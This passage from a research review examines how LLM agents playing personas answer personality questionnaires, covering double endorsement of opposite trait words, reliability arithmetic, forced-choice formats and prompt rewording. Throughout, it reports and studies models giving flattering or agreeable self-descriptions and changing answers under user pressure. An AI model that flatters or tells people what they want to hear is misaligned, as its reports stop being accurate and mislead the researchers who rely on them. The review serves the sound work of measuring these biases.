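Those new pairs would be less exact opposites, which makes a positive slope harder to interpret. A pleasant character may be both thrifty and generous, and accurate ratings would then look like flattery. Characters with unpleasant biographies would help distinguish the two. If a character described as mean with money and wasteful still denies being stingy and extravagant, the biography can't be the reason.

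### Ratings of how desirable each word is

The analysis also needs a measure of desirability that doesn't come from the agents' answers. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) provides one for 500 adjectives. About 200 American adults rated each word from −3 to +3 for how desirable society considers the trait. "Trustworthy" had the highest average, 2.69, and "racist" the lowest, −2.70. Respondents could also say they didn't know a word, which would help identify obscure ones.

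Few words had average ratings near zero, and people disagreed most about those that did. "Controlled" averaged −0.06, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.83, compared with 0.73 for "trustworthy". Many people evidently considered "controlled" good or bad rather than neutral.

An agent may take the favourable sense of a word that is neutral only on average. It would then accept both words in a neutral pair, which would make the line too high at D = 0 and look like agree bias. Pairs such as "kind" and "unkind" are a better guide to agree bias because people broadly agree on how favourable each word is. If S is higher for neutral pairs than for these, positive reframing is a likely reason, especially if the difference is largest for words that people disagree about.

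The list can cover at most 500 of the 1,710 adjectives. A second source is *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, in which 70 British undergraduates rated the likeability of 557 traits from a slightly updated version of Anderson's 1968 list. Another 32 students rated how well they knew what the words meant.

A model could supply the missing values. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 questionnaire statements, using instructions from earlier studies of people, and compared the models' ratings with those of Britz and colleagues. Ratings from both people and GPT-4 would be useful for words like "impressionable". If people consider the word mildly critical but GPT-4 rates it as desirable, flattery becomes a better explanation for why the agents accepted it.

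An even more direct check would use Okada and colleagues' two instructions, to answer honestly and to make the best possible impression. If an agent accepts "impressionable" more strongly under the second instruction, it is treating the word as a compliment. If it switches to denying the word, it is treating it as a criticism, and flattery is a poor explanation for its original answer.

### Asking for the explanation first

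GPT-4 gave each rating before its explanation. Reversing the order would show whether double endorsement depends on committing to a rating first.

If GPT-4 tends to agree and then justifies its answer, having it explain each word before rating it might make it accept both opposites less often. If it accepts both because it reads each in a suitable sense, it should still accept both, and its explanations should predict its ratings. For example, an agent should deny being "impressionable" if it explains the word as gullible, but accept it if it explains the word as open to new ideas.

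To separate flattery from flexible meaning, the researcher could add a fact to the biography, such as that Lee Scott's friends easily talk him into things. An agent that uses words flexibly but accurately should mention this when it explains "impressionable" and have more trouble accepting "unimpressionable". If the agent ignores the fact and still describes him as a willing learner who holds firm under pressure, it is probably flattering him.

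In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested a similar change on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Four small open models either gave only a number or wrote a justification first. They answered without personas, and Libovický compared their average answers with those of people in several countries.

When the models generated text with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, justifying the answer first brought three of them closer to the American averages. The fourth, EuroLLM, moved further away, and its average squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.059 to 0.125. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, justifying the answer first doubled the Mistral model's error, from 0.094 to 0.188.

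Justifying first also made the correlations between a model's answers to different questions stronger in three models and much weaker in Qwen 2.5. The order clearly matters, but these results give no reason to assume that explaining first makes answers more consistent. Some of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested on geography questions contradicted themselves even though they reasoned before answering.

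### Showing both words together

No GPT-4 prompt included both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable". A researcher could put both in one prompt and ask for a separate nine-point rating of each. If the model had been using different senses or standards in separate prompts, most agents should then accept one word and deny the other.

If an agent accepted both opposite words and explained how they fit together, that would be good evidence for flexible meaning, the explanation that agents use the words for different things. If agents accepted both words less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because a capable model may notice the contradiction and correct it whatever caused the original answers.

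A weaker version of this test would show the agent its rating of one word when it rates the other. Evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Mercer and colleagues cite a 2022 study of GPT-3 in which including previous answers improved the results, but *CAPE* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered personality questions less consistently when its earlier answers remained in the conversation. The model sometimes tried to match those answers and sometimes guessed at a pattern the user might expect.

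### Opposite traits on a shared scale

Prama and colleagues showed both words of a pair together on a single scale in their September 2026 study of 22 models, so their results can't show whether a model would endorse both words. They also can't show whether it would reject both, because the prompt defined the midpoint as "neutral, balanced, mixed, or not especially relevant".

The answers can still reveal contradictions between pairs. Prama and colleagues used the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, collected through an online quiz, to calculate how traits usually occur together. For example, people who rate a character as introverted often also rate that character as reserved. For each model, they predicted its rating on every pair from its ratings on the other 463, then correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. A model that rated itself both introverted and exuberant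 would have a lower correlation.

GPT-5.0 had the highest correlation, 0.87, and all 12 models that the study classed as closed-source scored at least 0.76. The ten open models ranged from −0.03 to 0.49. Llama 4 scored 0.08, and its answers described it as kind and respectful but also as traitorous and incompetent.

A high score could also come from flattery, because people tend to rate heroes favourably on many traits at once, and a model that gave itself every compliment would match that pattern fairly well. GPT-5.0's most prominent traits included "cooperative", "attentive" and "clean".

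Low scores are also ambiguous. The favourable word is sometimes at 0 and sometimes at 100, so a model that preferred high numbers would appear to contradict itself even if it had no tendency to accept both opposites. Randomness in the models' answers may also have contributed to low scores. Prama and colleagues state in one place that they used the same randomness setting for every model, and in another that the closed models answered without randomness. If the second statement is correct, part of the gap between open and closed models may come from this difference in settings.

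The study's word list would still be useful for testing current models directly. It includes contrasting compliments, such as "brave" and "careful", and contrasting criticisms, such as "gullible" and "cynical". Socially desirable responding predicts that a model asked about each word separately will accept both "brave" and "careful" but deny both "gullible" and "cynical".

### Comparing a model before and after preference training

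If preference training causes the flattery, the slope in the signed-sum analysis should be steeper after training than before. If training instead rewards agreement, as Sühr and colleagues suspected, the whole line should move up. Both changes could occur together, so counting double endorsements before and after training would not be enough to tell them apart. If the model already accepts both words in loose pairs before preference training, it more likely learned this from the way people write.

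Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they did not include opposite words, and their comparison covered several kinds of training at once. A better test would use an open model with a saved version from each training stage, which could separate the effect of training on human preferences from that of training on example answers.

An untrained model is hard to question because it continues text and may not follow instructions. The researcher can instead calculate how likely it is to produce each of the nine ratings and take a weighted average:

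expected rating = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 9 × p₉

Here p₁ is the probability of "Extremely Inaccurate", p₉ is the probability of "Extremely Accurate", and the nine probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The two words' expected ratings can then replace r₁ and r₂ in the signed sum.

The researcher should measure answer probabilities in the trained version as well as the untrained one, because different measures can give very different results. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assigned to ready-made replies to everyday questions. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the rankings based on reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.26 and 0.11. Comparing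 an untrained model's probabilities with a trained model's written answers could make a difference in method look like an effect of training.

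## What double endorsement does to the validity of a simulated questionnaire

Double endorsement, whatever its cause, can produce a score that doesn't show where a character stands on the trait. How much this reduces validity depends on whether the questionnaire has reverse-keyed items and how much the agents differ in their tendency to accept both words. No published study seems to have measured the reduction directly for opposite trait words, but arithmetic and Mercer and colleagues' results give some idea of its size. The larger studies of simulated respondents concern their accuracy in general.

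### One agent, three scores

Suppose a test of how impressionable someone is consists of two words, "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", each rated from 1 to 9. The scorer reverses the second rating and averages the two:

score = (r₁ + 10 − r₂) / 2 = 5 + (r₁ − r₂) / 2

| Agent | "Impressionable" | "Unimpressionable" | Score from both words | Score from "impressionable" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
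| Accepts both | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Neutral on both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Denies both | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Accepts only the first | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The first three agents get the same combined score from the two words, although they gave very different answers. The agent that accepts both words would score 8 without the reverse-keyed word, and 2 if the test kept only "unimpressionable" and reversed its score. It can therefore appear very impressionable, average or hardly impressionable, depending on which words the test developer chose.

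Double endorsement is harmless when the bias adds the same amount to both ratings, because the score depends only on the difference between them. The slightly impressionable character from the earlier example had accurate ratings of 6 and 4, which flattery raised to 8 and 6. Both pairs give a score of 6.

This stops working near the end of the scale. A very impressionable character with accurate ratings of 8 and 2 should score 8. If a bias adds three points to each rating, the first can only rise to 9, the maximum, while the second rises to 5, and the score falls to 7.

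Reversal also fails if the agent uses the words for two different traits. A character who learns readily and resists pressure might accurately rate the two words 8 and 7. Reversing the 7 and averaging the ratings gives 5.5, which describes neither trait.

### How reliability can become negative

Double endorsement can also affect Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether items agree with one another. When all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r. Researchers call this version standardised alpha:

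alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three invented agents show how it can fall below zero:

| Agent | "Impressionable" | "Unimpressionable" | "Unimpressionable" after reversal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

All three agents accept both words, and agent C accepts both most strongly. The raw ratings correlate at +0.5, so reversing one of them changes the correlation to −0.5. With two items, alpha is then 2 × (−0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or −2. If the scorer forgot to reverse the second word, alpha would be much higher, at 0.67, but the score would make no sense.

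Double endorsement lowers alpha only if some agents do it more than others. Let T be an agent's level on the trait and B its tendency to accept both words, so that its ratings are 5 + T + B and 5 − T + B. If T and B are unrelated and there is no random error, the correlation after reversal is

r = (variance of T − variance of B) / (variance of T + variance of B)

In the example, the variance of B is three times that of T, which gives a correlation of −0.5. If every agent had the same B, its variance would be zero and the correlation would be +1. A researcher could therefore see an excellent alpha even if every agent accepted both words.

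The effect is also smaller in a longer questionnaire. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81. They form 45 pairs, and if the correlation in one pair fell to −0.5 while the others stayed the same, alpha would fall only to 0.80.

### The negative alphas in the HEXACO replication

Mercer and colleagues found negative alphas in the five-factor and six-factor solutions, which they rejected in favour of ten factors. In the five-factor solution, alpha was −0.56 for the factor they named Assertiveness and −0.39 for Provincial. In the six-factor solution, three factors had negative alphas, the lowest being −0.47 for Dominance. Either a scoring choice or agents' acceptance of opposite words could have produced these values.

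Factor analysis gives each word a loading, which measures how strongly the word is associated with a factor. A word with a negative loading describes the opposite end of the factor, as "masculine" does on a factor where "womanly" has the highest loading. As with "tends to be lazy", the scorer has to reverse such words before calculating alpha, or consistent answers will look unreliable. If "unkind" were not reversed, a correlation of −0.5 between "kind" and "unkind" would again give an alpha of −2.

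Mercer and colleagues don't mention reversing words with negative loadings when they describe the calculation, and several results suggest that they didn't reverse them. In the ten-factor solution, Dishonesty had an alpha of 0.94 and Disagreeableness 0.93, and at most five of the 30 leading words on each factor loaded in the opposite direction. The factor that separated feminine from masculine words had an alpha of only 0.55, although its four leading words had some of the largest loadings in the study.

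The factor for lack of conscientiousness had an alpha of 0.45. In classical test theory, a score can't correlate with another measure more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, which is 0.67 in this case. Yet the agents' scores on this factor had an absolute correlation of 0.93 with their conscientiousness scores on the HEXACO inventory. The alpha and the scores may come from different sets of words, but the gap would also make sense if the alpha was calculated without reverse-scoring the reversed words.

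The negative alphas could also come from poorly grouped words, which is the explanation Mercer and colleagues suggest. They are not evidence of positive reframing until someone reverse-scores the relevant words in the published ratings and recalculates alpha.

### What standardising the ratings removes

Mercer and colleagues' standardising of each agent's ratings would have removed any constant tendency to agree. The usual formula shows why:

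z = (rating − the agent's mean rating) / the agent's standard deviation

Suppose an agent's ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A rating of 8 then has a standardised score of +2. If the agent had added one point to every rating, the 8 would be a 9 and the mean would be 5, so the standardised score would still be +2. The added point would affect the standardised scores only if some ratings were already at the top of the scale and could not rise.

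Subtracting the agent's mean leaves most of the flattery in place, because flattery doesn't affect all words equally. If it added two points to 300 of the 1,710 adjectives, the mean would rise by 0.35, and subtracting it would leave about 1.65 of the two points. If flattery also took two points off 300 insults, the mean wouldn't change and subtracting it would remove nothing.

Mercer and colleagues also standardised between agents. If this meant centring each word on its average over all 310 agents, it would have hidden any contradiction that the agents shared. For example, if every agent had rated both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" 8, every agent's score for both words would have become zero. The personality structure they recovered is therefore compatible with widespread double endorsement, but it also shows that the contradictions did not obscure the differences between characters.

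The contradictions probably affected only a small part of the questionnaire. About 58 of the 342 antonym pairs scored below 0.75. These pairs contain at most 116 words, about 7% of the list, and only two of them are known examples of reframing. A factor based on hundreds of adjectives can still be valid despite these contradictions, but a test of impressionability based on just two contradictory words could not.

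### How accurate simulated respondents can be

The best results for simulated respondents come from Park and colleagues, who tested agents on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents chose the same answer as their human counterparts 60.4% of the time when given only demographic facts, 69.4% when given an interview, and 72.8% when given both an interview and other survey answers. After two weeks, the participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

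The study's best-known figure comes from an earlier version. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites it as a relative accuracy of 85%, which means the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. In the latest figures, the best agents reach 92% on that measure. But choosing the most common answer to every question is right 59.3% of the time, which gives a relative accuracy of 75%, and agents with only demographic facts reach 76%. Most of the score therefore requires no knowledge of the individual, though the interviews do improve accuracy.

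Accuracy on single answers also can't reveal double endorsement, which only appears when a researcher compares two answers from the same agent. In this invented example, people treat the two words as opposites and agents do not:

| Respondents | "Impressionable" | "Unimpressionable" | Score from both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The other half of the people | 2 | 8 | 2 |
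| Half of the agents | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| The other half of the agents | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In both groups, half of the ratings of each word are 8 and half are 2, and the average score is 5. Comparing the two groups' answers one question at a time would show a perfect match. But no agent answers like any of the people, and the agents show none of the people's differences in impressionability.

### Matching answers without matching people

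*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) introduces a measure that can detect this kind of mismatch. Six models answered 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, one on values and one on elections. For each real respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko found the simulated respondent whose full set of answers was most similar. They took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had such a match and divided it by the equivalent distance between real respondents. A result of 1 means that the simulated sample resembles the people as closely as another human sample would.

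| Source of the answers | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second method ignores all connections between a person's answers, so it could easily combine opposite opinions, but it still came closer to real respondents than any of the six models did. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. Both methods used answers from the very people in the comparison, an advantage the language models did not have. Larger models and more reasoning sometimes helped, but no setting beat the copula.

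Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the models' answers so that each question had the same distribution as in the human data. This lowered the gap to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the values survey, which was better than drawing each answer separately but still worse than the copula. Similarly, correcting the average rating of "impressionable" would not fix an agent that also accepted "unimpressionable". However, the surveys contained no test of opposite trait words, so the gap may have other causes.

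*Plausible but Not Valid* reached a similar result with workplace questionnaires. It gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. It then rated how similar the answers were to human data, combining six kinds of comparison into a score of up to 1. The best model scored 0.81 and a Gaussian copula scored 0.82. The employees' own answers scored 0.89.

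Because of these differences, a statistical model trained on simulated answers predicted real people's results worse than guessing the average for everyone, with an R² of −0.14. The same method trained on human answers reached 0.28. The simulated answers also produced false evidence of mediation, in which one factor affects another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. Of seven mediation paths that were not significant in the human data, four were significant in the simulated data.

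A bias towards flattering answers could create such false relationships on scales without reverse-keyed items, and the job performance questionnaire in this study has none. Suppose two traits are unrelated, but some agents accept favourable statements more readily than others. If the bias B affects both scores and varies as much between agents as each trait does, the scores will correlate at

variance of B / (variance of T + variance of B) = 0.5

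On two evenly balanced scales, B would cancel out and the correlation would be zero. This is only a possible explanation for the false paths, because *Plausible but Not Valid* did not isolate their cause.

The study found that simulated answers tend to be too coherent, which makes reliability look better than it would in people. Park and colleagues found the same problem, and using even their best-informed agents removed only 60% of the excess correlation between items. Double endorsement of reverse-keyed pairs lowers alpha, so the two errors could offset each other and produce a value that looks normal.

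### Groups and individuals

The Pew Research Center's test of 30 September 2026 found problems with group comparisons as well as overall opinion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Personality scores could plausibly have the same problems, since Mercer and colleagues' agents relied on occupational stereotypes and all agreed on some words.

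*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured this exaggeration in four models. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence real Americans had in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. When the task was to find the group most likely to give a certain answer, the models chose the wrong group in about half of the American cases. But they reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

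*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) is more optimistic about broad groups. Suchecki and Florès used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to build 14,000 agents from the attributes of real respondents to a European survey. The agents' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person they copied. Suchecki and Florès therefore consider the agents suitable for comparing broad groups but not for representing individuals. Given the errors that Chen and colleagues found, even group comparisons need checking against people's answers.

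Repeating the questionnaire would not fix this. In Suchecki and Florès's test, repeated answers from the same persona varied only 12% as much as people differed after allowing for their profiles. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a marketing study that repeated a survey on meat alternatives over three weeks with both people and models. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results, but not as good at reproducing the human ones. A model that reliably accepts both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" would also pass a repeatability test.

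### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Even if a model's answers to a questionnaire were free of contradictions, that would still not show that its scores predict its behaviour elsewhere. Han and colleagues tested whether scores predict behaviour by giving 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and five behavioural tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, only 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

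Some large models had better results. The links went in the expected direction 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. These models are at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

One of Han and colleagues' tasks comes close to measuring whether a model is impressionable. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Telling a model to play an agreeable character greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it changed its answer. If Lee Scott's agent calls itself both impressionable and unimpressionable, the same task could show which rating, if either, predicts its behaviour.

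Park and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and choices. Interviews and survey data helped their agents predict people's attitudes and personality scores, but not their decisions in economic games played for real money. The average error in the games was 0.29 with this information and 0.27 with demographic facts alone.

### Which uses are most at risk

Double endorsement affects individual profiles the most. An average over 310 agents can hide a few contradictions, but a designer who wants to know whether one character is easily influenced may get a score of 5, which could mean "average", "both" or "neither". The problem is worse in a short test, where a single reframed pair can determine the result.

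Double endorsement can also distort findings about how traits relate to one another. A shared bias can create correlations on scales that contain only favourable items, while contradictory answers can weaken or reverse correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The low alphas that Petrov and colleagues found with demographic personas are another reason for caution.

Agents may also all give the respectable answer to sensitive items. Mercer and colleagues had to drop the seven adjectives that every agent in their main population rated the same, because an item with no variation can't correlate with anything. They also dropped an adjective that resembles a racial slur, after a content filter withheld the answers of 225 agents. Balanced scoring doesn't help if an agent rejects two opposite faults. A character written as mean with money who denies being stingy and also denies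 being extravagant will score as average.

Double endorsement should distort broad averages on balanced scales less, because an equal bias on both words cancels out. These averages can still be wrong for other reasons, as the Pew test showed. The risk is lowest when researchers only want a rough idea of which hypothesis to test next, as long as they run the test itself with people.

Another relatively safe use of agents is checking the wording of a new questionnaire. The polling company Gallup sees potential in this, though it promises never to present simulated responses as human ones. If agents accept both words of a pair, their explanations may reveal an ambiguity that the test developer missed, and a few interviews with people could confirm it.

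Choosing items based on the simulated statistics is much riskier. A developer who saw "unimpressionable" correlate negatively with the rest of a scale after reverse-scoring would normally discard it. Discarding it would raise alpha, but the remaining items would give a high score to any agent that accepted every item.

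## Whether question format, wording or richer personas reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce flattering answers by making models choose between statements, rewording the questions, replacing questionnaires with indirect tasks and giving agents richer personas. Some of these methods helped, but they usually reduced accuracy or stability. Almost all the evidence concerns socially desirable answering in general. Only longer biographies seem to have been examined on antonym pairs, and in Mercer and colleagues' study they were associated with slightly higher consistency scores. The other methods' likely effect on an agent that accepts both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" has to be inferred from how they work.

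### Repairing the questionnaire or replacing it

Some researchers treat the bias as a measurement problem that psychologists already know how to reduce in people. Okada and colleagues, for example, adapted a question format that makes it harder for people to fake a good impression. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that adjective-based tests may suit language models better than other tests, because they are built on language. That seems doubtful for a word like "impressionable", since a single adjective doesn't show which sense the researcher means.

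Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human tests are the wrong instruments for language models. They note that a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number, even though the robot has no pulse. They think a language model's personality score may be just as meaningless, because test developers calibrated the test on people. They want researchers to develop new tests based on how AI systems actually differ.

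Before anyone applies a human test to models, Sühr and colleagues would require evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the items work in the same way for both groups. In a simple model, the answer to an item is

X = α + λ × ξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's level on the trait, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, α is the item's baseline and ε is random error. If people and agents have different values of α or λ, the same answer can reflect different levels of the trait.

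Agents could endorse both words because of a difference in either α or λ. Flattery or a bias towards agreeing that affects all agents equally would raise α for both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", and a researcher who knew the size of the shift could subtract it. But if the agents use the two words for different traits, λ is wrong, and correcting the average won't make the ratings measure one trait.

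Researchers have the strongest reason to replace human tests when they want to describe the model itself. An agent playing Lee Scott, however, is supposed to imitate a person, so it makes sense to ask whether it answers a human questionnaire as a person would. Even then, its score can replace a person's only if the items work the same way for both. A human-like average is poor evidence of this, because a model that gives every item the same rating can also score near the middle of the scale after reverse-scoring. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale.

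### Choosing between equally flattering statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one alone. If both are equally flattering, a respondent who wants to look good has no reason to prefer either. Okada and colleagues built such a test from 60 Big Five statements arranged in 30 pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability on a nine-point scale, and the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties".

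Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 personas with known scores on all five traits. Each persona rated the 60 statements individually on a seven-point scale and also compared them in 30 pairs, on a scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Each persona completed both formats twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

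Comparisons need special scoring. If each pair simply gave one point to the chosen statement's trait, every persona would have 30 points in total, so a high score on one trait would force a low score on another. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which the answer depends on

preference for the right statement = (a₁ × θ₁ − a₂ × θ₂) / √2

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the persona's levels on the traits that the right and left statements measure. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ give how strongly each statement reflects its trait, and they are negative for reverse-keyed statements. Fitting this model to all the answers together gives each persona a separate score on every trait.

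The effect of the instruction to look good was then

d = average of (fake-good score − honest score) / standard deviation of those differences

The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a more desirable answer. As an invented example, if agreeableness rises by 0.6 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.3, d is 2. Because the divisor measures how much the change varies between personas, a small shift that is nearly the same for every persona can produce a large d.

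With ordinary ratings, all 45 shifts (nine models on five traits) were statistically significant and in the desirable direction. With forced choice, only four were significant, although some models still shifted noticeably. Forced choice also usually weakened the correlation between the personas' estimated and intended scores under honest instructions, but most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. The weaker correlations may be partly because the forced-choice test had only 30 answers per persona, compared with 60 for the ratings.

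However, the design may make flattery look rarer than it is. In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. A model could make a persona more agreeable and more conscientious by the same amount. If the two statements in a pair reflect these traits equally strongly, the preference between them wouldn't change, so the test would miss the flattery.

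Part of the improvement may come from socially desirable responding that the format cannot detect, and the check against the intended scores does not rule this out. A test could perfectly measure which of a persona's traits are high compared with its other traits, but miss how desirable the whole profile is. Given the correlations between traits that Okada and colleagues used to generate the personas, such a test would still correlate at about 0.74 with the intended scores, which they would count as strong. The real test probably captures some of the profile's overall desirability, because some statements reflect their traits more strongly than others.

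The experiment also measures how far a model can distort its answers when told to. Every condition included one of the two instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models make their characters look better without being told to, as GPT-4 may have done with "impressionable".

Forced choice does not always change the findings. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either choose one of three strategies for handling emotions or rate all three from 1 to 5. The links between the characters' Big Five traits and their strategies were largely the same in both formats. This suggests that ratings can capture differences between characters, but it doesn't show that the ratings are free of social desirability bias, because a bias shared by all the characters would not change those links.

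Okada and colleagues' pairs always combine statements about different traits, so an agent never has to choose between opposites. If "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" were each paired with an equally desirable word about tidiness, an agent could still choose both. Matching by desirability might even fail for such words, because it relies on average ratings. An agent that reads "impressionable" in its favourable sense would see it as more desirable than its average rating.

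### Opposites at the two ends of one scale

An agent cannot endorse both of two antonyms when they are at opposite ends of a single scale. *LMLPA* (2024) lists 50 such scales, including unkind to kind and inflexible to flexible, labelled from "very" one word, through neither, to "very" the other. An agent that would have accepted both words has to choose one or answer near the middle, as in Prama and colleagues' study.

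Putting the two words at opposite ends of a single scale is useful if they are opposites and the researcher needs only one score. But it does not remove the cause of the double endorsement. If the agent takes "impressionable" to mean willing to learn and "unimpressionable" to mean resistant to pressure, it has to weigh two traits against each other, and a middling answer does not show how strongly it endorses either one.

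People's ratings show this is a real risk. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) examined a method in which people describe things using contrasts they choose themselves. If the two ends of a contrast were true opposites, separate ratings of them should correlate at −1. For all four contrasts tested, a two-dimensional model fitted the ratings better than a one-dimensional model. People also often needed prompting to come up with an opposite, which suggests some may rate mainly one end of a scale and ignore the other.

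Researchers can still detect a preference for compliments with single scales if they compare two of them using Peabody's method. The *LMLPA* list includes both scales from his example, extravagant to thrifty and stingy to generous.

### Rewording the question

Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on ten questions from an American election survey. They rewrote the questions in the third person and with more neutral wording, reversed the direction of a question, told the model to value logic and objectivity, or told it that there were no desirable answers and nobody would judge it. They later tested the third-person framing alone.

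The measure of bias is the gap between how far the agents' answers and real respondents' answers lean towards the desirable option. For example, if 70% of agents and 50% of people choose that option, the gap is 0.2. The table shows the average size of the gap and how much each prompt changed it. An asterisk marks a change that was reliable across questions.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
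|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (size of gap) | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Assurance of no judgement | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person framing was the most reliable change, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in the two models it helped. It did not help the larger Llama model, which already gave more polarised answers than people did. Most of the other average effects may have depended on the particular questions. Promising not to judge the answers made GPT-4.1-mini's bias worse, perhaps because the promise drew attention to being judged, although Chapala and colleagues did not test this.

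Because the desirable answers were also more left-leaning, a smaller gap could mean that the models became less left-leaning. The question about drug addiction is a better test because left and right differ only slightly on it. On that question, third-person framing reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap from 0.30 to 0.24, so politics probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On the other weakly partisan question, about gender roles, the framing increased the smaller Llama model's gap from 0.24 to 0.30.

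With the full rewording, GPT-4.1-mini improved on much the same questions in the 2020 and 2024 American surveys. But in a different survey covering the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, answers to only two of the eight questions with a clear desirable answer improved in all three countries.

Chapala and colleagues suggest three reasons why asking in the third person might reduce the bias. The model may be less likely to treat the question as an evaluation, which Salecha and colleagues found makes its answers more socially desirable. It may be less prone to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a character to predicting what such a person would say. A personality questionnaire could apply this by asking how Lee Scott would rate himself instead of telling the model that it is Lee Scott. No one seems to have tried this with antonym pairs. It would still leave the two words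 in separate prompts, and a model can also describe someone too favourably in the third person.

True opposites are hard to write, as the reversed questions show. One original question described a family where the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. In the reversed version, both partners shared both kinds of work. All three models did much worse on the reversed version, probably because it described a different arrangement rather than the exact reverse. A list of trait words has the same problem if "unimpressionable" means more than the absence of impressionability.

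Another approach is to make it less obvious what a question measures. Song and colleagues reworded 84 items from a values questionnaire and a Big Five questionnaire in this way. For example, they changed "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewording and 24% afterwards.

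Some of the earlier consistency may have come from models recognising the trait and answering every item about it alike, so the lower consistency with the new wording may not be entirely a loss of reliability. On average, answers to the rewritten questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the models' preferred replies to everyday questions. Song and colleagues did not report whether the new wording made the answers less flattering.

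Replacing trait words with descriptions of behaviour could reduce double endorsement if the cause is that the words have flexible meanings. "Changes his plans when friends push him to" leaves less room for a favourable reading than "impressionable", and its opposite is easier to write. A smaller change would be to write each answer option as a complete sentence. Huang and colleagues found that this made agents answer more like people. It would make the rating scale clearer, but the trait word would remain just as ambiguous.

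### Stories and inkblots instead of ratings

In a projective test, the respondent tells a story about an ambiguous picture, says what an inkblot looks like or completes an unfinished sentence, and a psychologist interprets the answers. This avoids asking respondents to describe themselves. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted these tests for agents, using newly generated pictures and sentence beginnings that models could not have memorised. One model played the character, and another scored its answers and used the scores to estimate personality traits or the risk of depression and suicide.

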